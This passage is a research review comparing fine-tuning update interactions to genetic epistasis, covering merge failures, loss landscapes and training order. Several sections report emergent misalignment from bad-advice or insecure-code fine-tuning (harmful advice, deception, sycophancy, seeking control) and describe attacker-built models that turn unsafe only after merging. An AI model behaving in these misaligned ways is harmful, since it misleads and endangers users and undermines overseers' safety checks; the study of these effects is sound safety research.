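| Cosine similarity of updates | Size of the interaction, R | Weak, 0.25 on nine new pairs (Zhu) |
| Sign conflict | Fall below the base model | More common in harmless merges (Lee and colleagues) |
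| Size of updates | Fall below the base model | Separates the merges almost perfectly (Lee and colleagues) |
| Subspace overlap | Accuracy retained by pairs | More overlap, better merges (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Distance between hidden states | Loss relative to specialised models | Significant for four of five methods (Cao and colleagues) |
| Distance between gradients | Accuracy retained by pairs | The steadiest signal (Zhou and colleagues) |

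Lee and colleagues look for catastrophic merge failures among models whose updates differ enormously in size, from light fine-tuning to a company's training on a vast amount of code. Zhou and colleagues rank pairs of CLIP models that share a training recipe and retain similar accuracy, so their updates probably vary too little in size to explain much. A measure that detects catastrophic failures may therefore be useless for ranking pairs that all merge fairly well, and a measure that ranks those pairs may be useless for detecting catastrophic failures.

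Subspace overlap is how much two updates act on the same main directions in each layer. TSV-Merge removes this overlap on the premise that it is the source of interference, whereas Zhou and colleagues find that pairs with more overlap merge better. Both can be right, because two tasks that rely on the same image features may support each other even if some of their changes conflict.

The angle between updates can also either help or hurt. McClendon cites one experiment in which making updates more alike ruined the merged model, and another in which cosine similarity correlated only weakly with the benefit of merging. The effect may depend partly on whether one adds or averages the updates. Adding two identical updates doubles their length and can overshoot, while averaging them leaves the update unchanged. Adding two perpendicular updates of equal length gives a sum only 1.4 times as long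 as either, but averaging them halves the strength of each.

Hidden states were good predictors for Cao and colleagues, but their usefulness for Zhou and colleagues depended on the model. Leaving out the activation measures lowered the average correlation by 0.06 for one of the two CLIP models and made almost no difference for the other. Zhou and colleagues averaged each model's activations over all the example images before comparing the models, so the measures may have missed differences that point in opposite directions on different images, which would cancel out. The gradient measures may also have contained some of the same information as the activation measures.

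### Interaction, failure and surprise

A merged model can have a large interaction, perform poorly, or behave in a way its developer failed to predict, and each can happen without the others. Zhu's six-update merges show how widely interaction and performance can diverge. All four methods in the table used the same updates at 1.5 times normal strength.

| Method | R | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
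| TIES | 93% | 0.84 |
| Trimming small changes only | 77% | 0.73 |
| DARE | 67% | 0.18 |
| Plain addition | 64% | 0.42 |

A developer who chose the merge with the smallest R would have picked plain addition, which lost more than half of the coding ability, over TIES, which kept most of it. When Zhu compared all four methods with the same additive prediction, R was nearly identical for all of them, so it could not be used to choose between them. The distance between the merged model's hidden states and those of the specialised models ranked the methods almost correctly, but it can only be measured after the merged model is built. In the larger model, R ranked the methods correctly in most settings, but it barely differed between methods in the settings where performance was worst.

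R also did not consistently track the drop in score as the number of updates changed. At normal strength, R rose steeply as Zhu merged more updates, but the average drop was 5.6 points for two updates, 3.2 for four and 12.0 for six. R was about 60 times as large with four updates as with two, yet the merged models did slightly better with four.

Predictability is a separate question. Zhu and colleagues correctly predicted which new pairs would have a large R and which a small one, so even a large interaction can be partly predictable. Lee and colleagues predicted three collapses without measuring any interaction in behaviour, but missed the one between two nearly identical coding models. What a developer can predict depends on which models they have already tested and whether they know how the behaviour responds to stronger and weaker updates.

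All of these studies measure collapse as a loss of ability, which ordinary benchmarks would reveal soon after merging. Lee and colleagues warn that their score does not cover safety, so a merged model that passes their check could still give harmful answers. They also warn that removing parts of an update could remove fragile safety training.

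## Do harmful side effects add up when narrow fine-tunes are combined?

Merging two broadly misaligned models gives a model about as misaligned as they are. Merging one of them with a harmless model can remove nearly all of the broad misalignment, although some of the narrow harm may remain.

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* compares both kinds of merge, using public adapters for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. One adapter was fine-tuned on bad medical advice and another on risky financial advice. Each makes the model give harmful answers in its own field (the narrow behaviour in the training data) and misaligned answers to unrelated questions (the side effect). The merges are weighted averages, so giving another adapter a 30% weight leaves the first at 70% of its strength.

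The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained after merging. For merges of the two misaligned adapters, 100% is the weighted average of their separate rates. For merges of the medical adapter with a benign one, 100% is the medical adapter's rate on its own.

| Partner's share of the merge | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, two misaligned adapters | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
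| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama, two misaligned adapters | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |

The last column implies a large positive interaction. Suppose each misaligned adapter at full strength makes 30% of answers misaligned. On Qwen, merging the medical adapter at half strength with a benign adapter would then make 0.3% of answers misaligned, while merging it with the financial adapter, also at half strength, would make 28.5% misaligned. If the financial adapter at half strength also produced only 0.3% on its own, ε would be about +28 percentage points. The true value is probably lower, because the financial adapter loses less of its effect when its weight is reduced. When each was merged on Qwen with a random adapter weighted at 25%, the financial adapter kept 87% of its broad misalignment and the medical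 one kept 38%.

Global epistasis could produce this whole interaction. The rows for the benign partner show that misalignment falls much faster than the adapter's strength, with only 10% left on Qwen at 60% strength. If the medical and financial adapters push the same hidden trait in the same direction, their effects on that trait add, and two adapters at half strength would push it as far as one at full strength. Because the rate of misaligned answers rises steeply with the trait, the combined rate would then be higher than the sum of the two separate rates.

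### Merging harmful models with harmless ones

When a misaligned adapter is merged with a benign one, the broad misalignment disappears at a lower benign share than the narrow harm does. With a 40% benign share on Qwen, the medical adapter kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its harmful medical answers. Across four misaligned adapters and seven mixing shares, the merged model kept significantly more of the narrow behaviour than of the broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons, and significantly less in none. A developer who tested such a merge only with general questions might find nothing wrong, even though the model still gave dangerous medical advice.

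The narrow behaviour seems to last longer because the update stores it more redundantly. When the researchers kept a random 60% of the update's entries and deleted the rest, Qwen retained about 30% of the narrow behaviour but never more than about 10% of the broad misalignment. Keeping only the largest quarter of the entries preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow behaviour, whereas keeping a random quarter preserved neither.

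The results also depend on the benign adapter and the merging method. In most of the experiments, the researchers rescaled the benign adapter to the same length as the misaligned one. Without rescaling, one adapter trained for information retrieval removed both the broad misalignment and the narrow behaviour at a share of only 10%. TIES merging removed more of both than plain averaging did. With a 10% benign share on Qwen, TIES left 48% of the broad misalignment and 66% of the narrow behaviour, while plain averaging left 85% of each.

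Dilution can weaken good behaviour too. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges instruction-tuned models with their base models, which amounts to weakening the instruction-tuning update. On a test of toxic language, the merged models became less safe as the base model's share grew, levelling off around the base model's score. Their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The loss of safety is not epistasis between updates, because only one update is involved.

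Developers can also merge models to restore safety. *SafeMERGE* (2025) combines a fine-tuned model with a safe one, but only in selected layers. For a Llama-3.1 model fine-tuned on school mathematics, the merged model was less harmful than even the original instruction-tuned model and slightly better at mathematics than the fine-tuned one. The main comparison covers the original, fine-tuned and merged models but not the safe model alone, so ε can't be calculated from it. The safe model might have the same effect with or without the mathematics update.

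Conversely, two safe models can merge into an unsafe one. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can build models that refuse harmful requests on their own but answer them after merging. This corresponds to the toy landscape with the values 0, 0, 0 and 1, where testing each update separately doesn't reveal the harm caused by combining them.

Further fine-tuning on good data is another way to combine a harmful update with a harmless one. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) first misaligned models with data from one of 12 combinations of a subject (medicine, finance or sports) and a task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). They then fine-tuned the models on good answers from one of the same 12 combinations. Good data from almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero, whether or not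 it matched the bad data. For example, if bad data alone raises the misalignment rate from 0% to 20%, good data alone leaves it at 0%, and bad data followed by good data also gives 0%, then ε is −20 points. The good data hides the effect of the bad data, as the gene for baldness hides the effects of other hair genes.

### Four kinds of bad data in one model

Nadaf ran the most detailed test of whether harmful side effects add up in joint training. The experiment kept the total amount of bad data at about 230,000 tokens and varied the number of subjects. The subjects were insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Nadaf trained one version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on all four, with a quarter of the data from each.

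Nadaf compared this model with three alternatives:

- Single-subject models, including one for each subject trained on just the quarter that it contributed to the mixture.
- A merge that added those four quarter-size updates at full strength.
- A model trained jointly on four harmless datasets of the same total size. These were secure code, good medical advice and two sets of technical questions and answers, because no suitable harmless versions of the financial and sports data existed.

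For each test question, Nadaf chose one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length in advance, rather than using answers the models wrote. The main measure is how much fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the misaligned answer, in nats. A rise of 0.69 nats doubles a probability. The numbers are large because each is a total over all the tokens in an answer.

| Model | Rise for misaligned answers | Rise for aligned answers | Difference |
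|---|---|---|---|
| Four bad subjects, joint training | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Four bad subjects, merged | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Four harmless datasets, joint training | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

On the main measure (the first column of numbers), joint training scored 12.6 nats higher than the merge (95% interval 9.3 to 16.0) and 13.0 nats higher than the harmless mixture (8.5 to 17.5). Nadaf calls the result superadditive and concludes that spreading bad data over more subjects makes a model more misaligned.

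By the definition of ε, however, the effects are strongly subadditive. The four quarter-size updates raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 108.6, 117.9, 122.8 and 122.9 nats, for a total of 472.2. The increase was 344 nats smaller than that total with joint training and 357 nats smaller with the merge. The merge had less effect than three of the four updates had alone.

Saturation explains much of this shortfall. Training on an eighth of the insecure code had almost as large an effect as training on all of it (105.6 against 111.8 nats), so four such effects could hardly add up. Nadaf therefore treats the sum as unreachable and compares joint training with the merge instead. Nadaf argues that if joint training only accumulated the changes that each subject causes separately, it would produce the same weights as the merge, and the two models would score the same however nonlinear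 the measure was.

Subtracting the merged model's result from the jointly trained model's compares two ways of combining all four subjects, which is a different quantity from ε. Joint training and merging diverge after the first step, as Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues showed for simple training. The 12.6-nat difference therefore shows that the two methods give different results, but not why. The merge may also have overshot, because it added four updates at full strength.

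The harmless mixture shows that training on any four subjects would not have been enough to produce the full effect, although harmless data accounts for 90% of the raw rise. The remaining 13.0 nats are the difference between bad and harmless data when four subjects are mixed. Testing whether variety makes bad data worse would also require measuring that difference within each single subject, but the experiment had no harmless single-subject models.

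A simpler comparison does support Nadaf's practical warning. The rise was between 111.8 and 120.8 nats when all the bad data was in one subject and 128.2 nats when the same amount was spread over four, so spreading it out did not dilute its effect on this measure.

The result is less secure on other measures. All the fine-tuned models also gave more probability to the aligned answers, for reasons that Nadaf could not identify. Subtracting that rise gives the full margin, in the last column, which shows how far the model's preference moved towards the misaligned answer. On this measure the merge did more harm than joint training, which scored 9.2 nats lower, with an interval from 5.4 to 12.9. Joint training still scored above the harmless mixture, but the gap shrank to 6.3 nats. Nadaf had chosen the first measure before the run, which guards against picking the more favourable one afterwards,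 but the full margin is at least as relevant to which kind of answer a model prefers.

The effect is also fairly small and uneven. The 12.6 nats are about a tenth of the total rise and well below the 47.3 that Nadaf had set in advance as a meaningful size. The model trained on finance and sports together exceeded the corresponding merge by 6.0 nats, while the two pairs that included code showed no difference. Nadaf also could not measure how well each model had learned its training data, so the effect might arise because the joint model learned its data better. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually rises as a model's error on the bad data falls.

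The models' written answers do not confirm the effect of variety either. A judge model rated 26.9% of the four-subject model's answers as misaligned, compared with 1.0% for the harmless mixture, so the bad content clearly mattered. Single-subject models averaged 15.4%, but the difference between that and 26.9% could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The code and finance pair had the highest rate, 41.0%, even though pairs with code had shown no interaction on the main measure.

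Rates like these also combine different kinds of misbehaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* distinguishes eight kinds, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and tests for them with 3,202 items. It cites an earlier finding that models trained on insecure code tend to try to gain control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. If one update mainly raised deception and another mainly raised discrimination, their total rates could add even if each update changed the behaviour that the other mainly raised. Calculating ε separately for each behaviour would reveal such changes.

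A harmless side effect gives a clearer case in which joint training does something that merging can't. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* also covers activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. Some of them can uncover a secret word that the other model has learned to conceal, although none was trained to do this. Two oracles trained on different tasks each succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, while an oracle trained on both tasks succeeded 23.7% of the time. Since the base model scores zero on this test, ε for joint training is at least +4.7 points. No merge of the two single-task oracles exceeded 12.6%.

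To see why, the researchers split the joint update into the part that a weighted sum of the two separate updates could reproduce and the remainder. The first part alone scored 9.7%, the remainder alone scored 0%, and the two together scored 23.7%, so the interaction between them added 14 points. Merging the separate updates cannot recover the remainder with any choice of weights, because neither update contains it.

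### One direction behind many side effects

A competing explanation for the four-subject experiment is that all the bad datasets change the same internal structure, which affects answers on every subject. If so, a second dataset strengthens the existing side effect rather than creating a new one.

Nadaf looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once with a system prompt that described the writer as reckless and once with one that described the writer as careful. Since the answers were identical, the differences in activations came from the descriptions of the writer. For each of the four subjects, Nadaf reduced these differences to four main directions, which define the persona subspace. The subspaces for different subjects had an overlap score of 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with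 less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%. In the opposite test, Nadaf added the persona subspace to the activations of the original model, without fine-tuning. At five increasing doses, the rates of misaligned answers were 0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. Adding a random direction had no effect.

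The treatment also eliminated the narrow behaviour in the training data, lowering its score from 0.902 to 0. The model had not learned to give bad advice in one subject while behaving well elsewhere. Nadaf points out that the narrow score is based on the same alignment scale, so anything that raises alignment everywhere automatically lowers the narrow score. The experiment therefore can't show whether the treatment removed a specifically harmful structure or the model's general ability to play a bad character.

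The subspace also seems more important for learning misalignment than for expressing it. Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misaligned answers. Other mechanisms may produce the rest, or removal at that stage may be a weaker intervention.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a similar direction in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Removing it from a model misaligned by overtly harmful data cut the misalignment rate from 21% to 10%. But steering the model away from the direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, by adding a constant push to its activations, had the opposite effect. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%, and in a smaller model from about 24% to 50%. Random pushes did not raise it. Nadaf summarizes their explanation this way: training compensates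 for the push, and the compensation may remain once the push is gone.

One account attributes the spread of misalignment to overlapping features rather than a persona. A model represents features, such as "medical topic" or "dangerous suggestion", as directions in its activations. It represents far more features than its activations have dimensions, so these directions can't all be perpendicular. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, moving the activations 10 units along the first also moves them 3 units along the second. Fine-tuning that strengthens the features in bad medical advice could strengthen neighbouring harmful features in the same way.

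Gouki Minegishi and colleagues proposed this account in 2026. According to Zhang and colleagues, Minegishi's team compared training data with a harmful direction and found that a shared geometry pushes the model's answers towards harm. Drake and Eberstadt report that the team also found that how close features are to each other predicts whether emergent misalignment appears.

Zhang and colleagues found that the more an evaluation prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed the two. Activations from before fine-tuning also predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. The particular training data could explain much of the rest.

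Both accounts describe pleiotropy more than epistasis, since neither needs a second update. But the shared-direction account suggests how two updates would combine if their pushes add along that direction. Two weak pushes would produce more misaligned answers than the sum of their separate effects, because the response rises steeply with dose in that range, as in the merges of half-strength adapters. Two strong pushes would produce fewer than the sum, because the response levels off, as in Nadaf's four-subject models. The same additive trait could therefore yield both large positive and large negative values of ε. However, the two experiments used different measures, so nobody has yet traced a single curve through both results.

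### The same bad data in different models

The effect of bad data also depends on the model trained on it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* compares fine-tuning on insecure code with fine-tuning on secure code in 12 open models, each with two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three others did with only one. Larger models were generally more affected. The correlation between model size and the effect was 0.67, with GPT-4o included.

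Results that change with the seed complicate the comparison with genetics. Fine-tuning a model twice on the same data with different seeds produces two different updates, so a dataset does not have a single fixed effect on a given model and is not equivalent to a single mutation. The updates may differ in direction or size, though the difference in measured results could also be only measurement error.

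Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment, with a correlation of −0.60. This resembles global epistasis in its broader biological sense, where the fitness of the genetic background predicts a mutation's effect. A simpler explanation might be that a model that already scores badly has less alignment to lose. The researchers warn that the pattern may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

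Misalignment from insecure code usually appeared late in training. At the last checkpoint before it became significant, the models had already learned 93% of the task on average. For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints the researchers couldn't access, training at 3% of the default learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Bad medical advice misaligned all 12 models tested, and did so early, after they had learned about 39% of the task on average. The finding that only two of 12 models are consistently vulnerable therefore applies to insecure code, not to harmful data in general.

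The training method also makes a difference. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model on the same insecure code in two ways. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment, so the outcome depends on how the dataset and the training method interact. This interaction is not epistasis between two updates.

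Even the format of the training data affects how misaligned a model becomes. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice while keeping the content the same. They also converted a dataset of unusual aesthetic preferences from chat into code. Misalignment was on average 52.5% lower with the code format. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task as the training data than to prompts on the same subject. For instance, a model fine-tuned on bad medical tutoring tended to be more misaligned when tutoring in finance than when summarising medical texts. A test that varied only the subject of its questions could therefore miss much of the variation in side effects.

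### Removing a direction taken from another model

If every misaligned model used the same direction, developers could find it in one model and remove it from the others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites 2025 work in which Anna Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models and used them to suppress misalignment across models. The 2026 paper also cautions that two models can use the same internal components for different functions.

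Li and colleagues found that the similarity depends on the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04. Li and colleagues then removed one direction at a time from the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

| Direction removed from the medical model | Misaligned answers |
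|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Its own misalignment direction | 1.3% |
| The insecure-code model's misalignment direction | 15.3% |

These results are compatible with Nadaf's evidence for shared structure. Nadaf found that three fine-tuned models shifted in nearly the same direction, but all three had been trained on advice. Code did share in the persona subspace of the model before fine-tuning, where it overlapped with medicine only slightly less than finance overlapped with sports. A model may therefore represent reckless programmers and reckless doctors similarly, yet change in different directions when it learns from each.

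The increase to 15.3% resembles sign epistasis, in which the same change helps in one background and harms in another. But here the opposite effects came from removing two different misalignment directions from the same model. Showing sign epistasis would also require removing the insecure-code direction from the insecure-code model and finding that misalignment fell. Even then, the change would be an edit to the model's activations, not a fine-tuning update.

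A mismatch of directions is the more cautious description, but it does not fully explain the result either. The two directions have a cosine of −0.04, so removing the insecure-code direction removes less than 0.2% of the medical direction's squared length. If that were the only effect, the rate should have stayed near 4.5%. The removed direction may also have carried something that restrained the medical model, such as a tendency to refuse, or removing almost any strongly used direction might have disturbed the model similarly. Removing other directions that the model uses equally strongly would help distinguish between these explanations.

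## Is the landscape rugged, and does the order of training matter?

Researchers who describe the "landscape" of a fine-tuned model may mean any of three things.

| Landscape | Places on the map | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Loss over weights | Every possible setting of the weights | The model's error on some training data |
| Behaviour over weights | Every possible setting of the weights | A measured behaviour, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests |
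| Behaviour over combinations | The 2^n models with each of n updates present or absent | The same measured behaviour |

Biologists' measures of ruggedness apply most directly to behaviour over combinations, but most of the evidence from language models concerns the other two landscapes. A smooth loss doesn't imply smooth behaviour. Suppose a model always gives its more likely response to a harmful request, and updates A and B each lower the log-odds of refusing by 2.

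| | Base | A or B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of refusing | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Probability of refusing | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| Loss on the refusal | 0.05 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Response | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |

If we add the updates gradually, the loss rises smoothly. The behaviour stays the same until the log-odds pass zero, then switches abruptly. Across the four combinations of updates, the rate of harmful answers is 0, 0, 0 and 1.

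A very uneven surface can also look smooth when only the combinations of updates are compared. Suppose a behaviour depends on two weights as f = x + y + 5 sin(2πx), and one update raises x from 0 to 1 while the other does the same to y. The models with neither update, one update or both have the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. These values are perfectly additive because the sine term is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the four models miss the large wave in between. In the earlier example the opposite happened, and a single smooth hill gave two peaks among the four models.

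### Flat regions with steep edges

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of three 7-to-8-billion-parameter models in random directions and tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Each score stayed flat up to some distance, a region they call a basin, and then collapsed. For safety in Qwen2.5-7B, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave the score unchanged when the random change to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. Larger models had larger basins. The safety basin was about as wide as the basin for general ability in Llama and Qwen, but much narrower in Mistral.

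When Chen and colleagues used the probabilities of answers instead of right-or-wrong scores, the landscape was smooth and had no such edge. The refusal example shows the same contrast. They argue that thresholds in word choice don't fully explain the basins, because a model's sentences often changed inside a basin while its final answer stayed correct. But a score that counts many different texts as the same correct answer also has a threshold.

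A basin would create strong epistasis between updates that look harmless on their own. Suppose it extends 10 units from the starting model in every direction, and two perpendicular updates are each 8 units long. Either update alone leaves the score unchanged. Their sum is 11.3 units long and puts the merged model outside the basin, so the entire drop in score comes from their interaction. Averaging the two updates would move the model only 5.7 units and keep it inside.

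Real basins do not extend equally far in every direction, however. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, every ability collapsed after a very short move. They also followed the directions of three actual updates, stretching each to the length of the random changes:

- Along the update that produced an official fine-tuned version of the Qwen model, the landscape looked much as it did in random directions.
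- Along an update from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, the basin was narrower and its sides were steeper.
- Along an update from ten steps of training on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities survived.

The size of a basin in random directions therefore says little about how far a particular update can go.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It reports that fine-tuning on harmless data systematically damages safety more often than it would if the weights moved in a random direction. A random direction would almost never overlap much with the few directions on which safety depends.

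### Curvature in a few directions

Random changes may do so little because only a few directions are steeply curved. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites work by Liang and colleagues in which a few directions accounted for most of the improvement during fine-tuning. It combines this finding with the idea that pretraining leaves the model in a broad region of low loss.

Further evidence comes from evolution strategies, a training method that makes random changes to the weights, scores the resulting models, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. According to *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), for every unit the method moves a language model in a useful direction, it moves the model 15,000 units in irrelevant ones. The model still improves as long as this irrelevant movement is small enough that curvature doesn't significantly reduce the reward. That would be impossible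 if the reward fell steeply in most directions.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko compared curvature directly in seven models. Curvature was 14,000 to 590,000 times as large along the direction in which the loss on a mixture of tasks changed fastest as in a typical random direction. They also found that loss and accuracy can respond very differently to the same move. In 13 of 15 tests, moving 0.01 units along a task's own steepest direction changed accuracy by no more than 2 points. In one small model, however, moving 0.1 units changed accuracy on yes-or-no questions to 73% in one direction and 27% in the other.

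Concentrated curvature helps explain why the angle between two updates poorly predicts how they interact. Suppose the curvature is 1,000 in one direction and zero in all others, and two updates, each of length 1, both move 0.1 units in the steep direction. By the formula ε ≈ ΔaᵀHΔb, their interaction is about 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10. The updates can still be perpendicular if their movements in the flat directions slightly oppose each other.

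The directions associated with emergent misalignment also appear to be steep. Nadaf extracted eight main directions from the weight updates of three models misaligned by training on bad advice, then measured how a behavioural loss grew as the original model's weights moved along each one. The aim was to test whether any direction was unusually flat, which could explain why a little training can shift a model's persona. In a flat direction, the loss would grow with the fourth power of distance or faster. The measured exponent was 2.001, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the loss.

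These directions differed from a matched set of random directions in their total curvature, which was 6.92 times as large. The curvature was also concentrated in fewer directions, equivalent to 3.6 equally curved ones, compared with 7.1 for the random set. If updates from different harmful datasets both move the weights along these few highly curved directions, the formula for ε predicts a strong interaction between the updates in this loss. However, Nadaf studied only one model and measured curvature around its original weights.

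None of these results shows that the loss is rugged. A surface can curve steeply in a few directions and still have a single lowest point. Also, measurements around one point can't show whether other low points or barriers exist farther away.

### Rugged prompts and rugged programs

Researchers have applied measures of ruggedness to language models in at least two settings, but in both of them the weights stay fixed.

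In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's accuracy changes with the wording of its instructions. They used a second model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. They then calculated a semivariogram, which is half the average squared difference in accuracy between prompts a given distance apart. This value starts low and rises slowly with distance on a smooth landscape, but soon reaches the level expected of unrelated prompts on a rugged one. A semivariogram gives much the same information as autocorrelation, but works for scattered points as well as for steps along a walk.

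Zhu, Smyth and colleagues found that the landscape was rugged for two of their three tasks, translating descriptions of financial formulas into code and completing jobs in simulated phone apps. It was smooth for the third, classifying financial terms, where accuracy stayed correlated over about four times the distance. Ruggedness did not determine which search method worked best, because the best method differed between the two rugged tasks. The team attributed this difference to the kinds of errors the model made on each.

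Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, studied computer programs that language models write and repeatedly revise. They ran searches of up to 2,000 programs on six tasks, such as finding short delivery routes, and compared six language models on the routing task. Two programs counted as neighbours if a model had produced one from the other. The landscapes were rugged, with many peaks, particularly for routing and packing problems. On the task of finding a formula for bacterial growth, 98% of the programs were far worse than the best one.

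We can't infer from either result that fine-tuned weights form a rugged landscape. A small change in meaning between two prompts does not correspond to a small change in weights, and a model can rewrite most of a program in one revision. Which programs count as neighbours in Liu and colleagues' landscapes depends on which language model does the rewriting. Both studies took their prompts or programs from a search for good solutions, so the samples don't represent all possible prompts or programs. Neighbouring merged models differ by exactly one update, which is much closer to the biological definition of neighbours.

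### When order matters although the result is the same

Mutations A and B give the same double mutant in either order, but sign epistasis can prevent an evolving population from acquiring mutations in some orders, as it does in the TEM-1 landscape. It also means that an early mutation can determine which later ones are beneficial.

*Epistatic pathways in evolvable mechanical networks* (Alqatari and Nagel, 2024) maps this effect completely in simulated networks of springs. When two points in such a network are pulled apart, a distant pair either moves apart too or moves together. Alqatari and Nagel built pairs of networks that had opposite responses and differed by up to 14 added or removed springs. They then calculated the response of every intermediate network. For 14 changes, there are 16,384 networks and about 87 billion orders in which the changes can be made.

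The researchers counted an order as open if every network along it had a strong enough response in one direction or the other. With no minimum strength, every order was open. As they raised the minimum, orders closed until none was left. In one pair with nine changes, the last order closed at 0.856, although they had tuned the two end networks to a strength of only 1. In about 60% of the pairs, the last open routes all passed through a single network or a single change. The number of open orders depends on both the landscape and the minimum strength.

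The same can happen when a company adds updates one at a time and tests every version. Suppose the base model gives harmful answers to 10% of risky requests, a coding update adds 8 percentage points and a safety update subtracts 6. The rates are 18% with coding alone, 4% with safety alone and 12% with both. If the company rejects any version above 15%, it can add both updates only by adding safety first. The effects here add exactly, so a fixed limit can make order matter even without epistasis.

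### When order changes the result

In sequential training, the order also changes the final weights. We can use calculus to find the difference for one small training step on each of two datasets. Let θ₀ be the starting weights and η the learning rate, which scales each step. Let g_a and g_b be the gradients of the two training losses at θ₀, and let H_a and H_b be the matrices of the losses' second derivatives.

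A step on dataset A moves the weights to θ₀ − ηg_a. This move changes the gradient for B to approximately g_b − ηH_b g_a. A step on B then gives

θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η(g_a + g_b) + η²H_b g_a

In the opposite order, the same reasoning gives

θ_BA ≈ θ₀ − η(g_a + g_b) + η²H_a g_b

Subtracting one from the other leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_b g_a − H_a g_b)

Mathematicians call the expression in brackets a Lie bracket. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) applied it to the order of training data from different domains.

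For example, a model might have a single weight x that starts at 0. Dataset A has the loss ½(x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1, and dataset B has the loss ½(x + 1)², which is lowest at x = −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step on A moves x to 0.1, and a step on B then moves it to −0.01. In the reverse order, x moves to −0.1 and then to 0.01. The difference between the two results is −0.02, as the formula predicts. With a learning rate of 1, each step moves x to the minimum of the current dataset's loss, so the model retains nothing from the earlier dataset. The formula therefore also describes forgetting.

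The Lie bracket differs from ε. It contains the curvature of the two training losses and changes sign if we swap A and B, while the formula ΔaᵀHΔb contains the curvature of the measured behaviour and stays the same. In the example, the separate updates are +0.1 and −0.1. If the measured behaviour is x itself, merging the updates gives 0 and ε is 0, but the two orders of training still end at different values.

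### How well the formula works

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko trained models on pairs of tasks in both orders, with one step per task. When they computed the formula from the same examples they trained on, the measured difference between the two orders was typically 1.002 times the predicted one. The learning rate at which order accounted for 10% of the total change in the weights ranged from 0.000017 to 0.05, depending on the model and the pair of tasks. In 15 of 41 cases, order mattered this much even though each update was small enough that its effect on the loss was easy to predict from the loss's slope.

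The formula can also be used to predict which order will give a lower loss on a third dataset, by multiplying the predicted difference in weights by the gradient of the third loss and checking the sign. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, tested this while training a small part of each model. With one step per dataset, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time for instruction tuning and 98.9% for training on preferences between answers. With 20 steps, accuracy fell to 73.1% and 72.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Real fine-tuning usually takes hundreds of steps or more.

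The formula failed a harder test by Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, who calculated the difference from one set of examples, trained on a second set and measured the effects on a third. The cosine between the predicted and actual differences in weights was typically only 0.04, and the forecasts of the change in loss were far worse than predicting no difference. The test had problems, since 61% of the cases needed a learning rate outside the planned range. It also required predicting the size of the effect, whereas Sweeney predicted only which order was better. Still, a developer would want forecasts that hold for new examples, and this test gives no reason to expect the formula to provide them.

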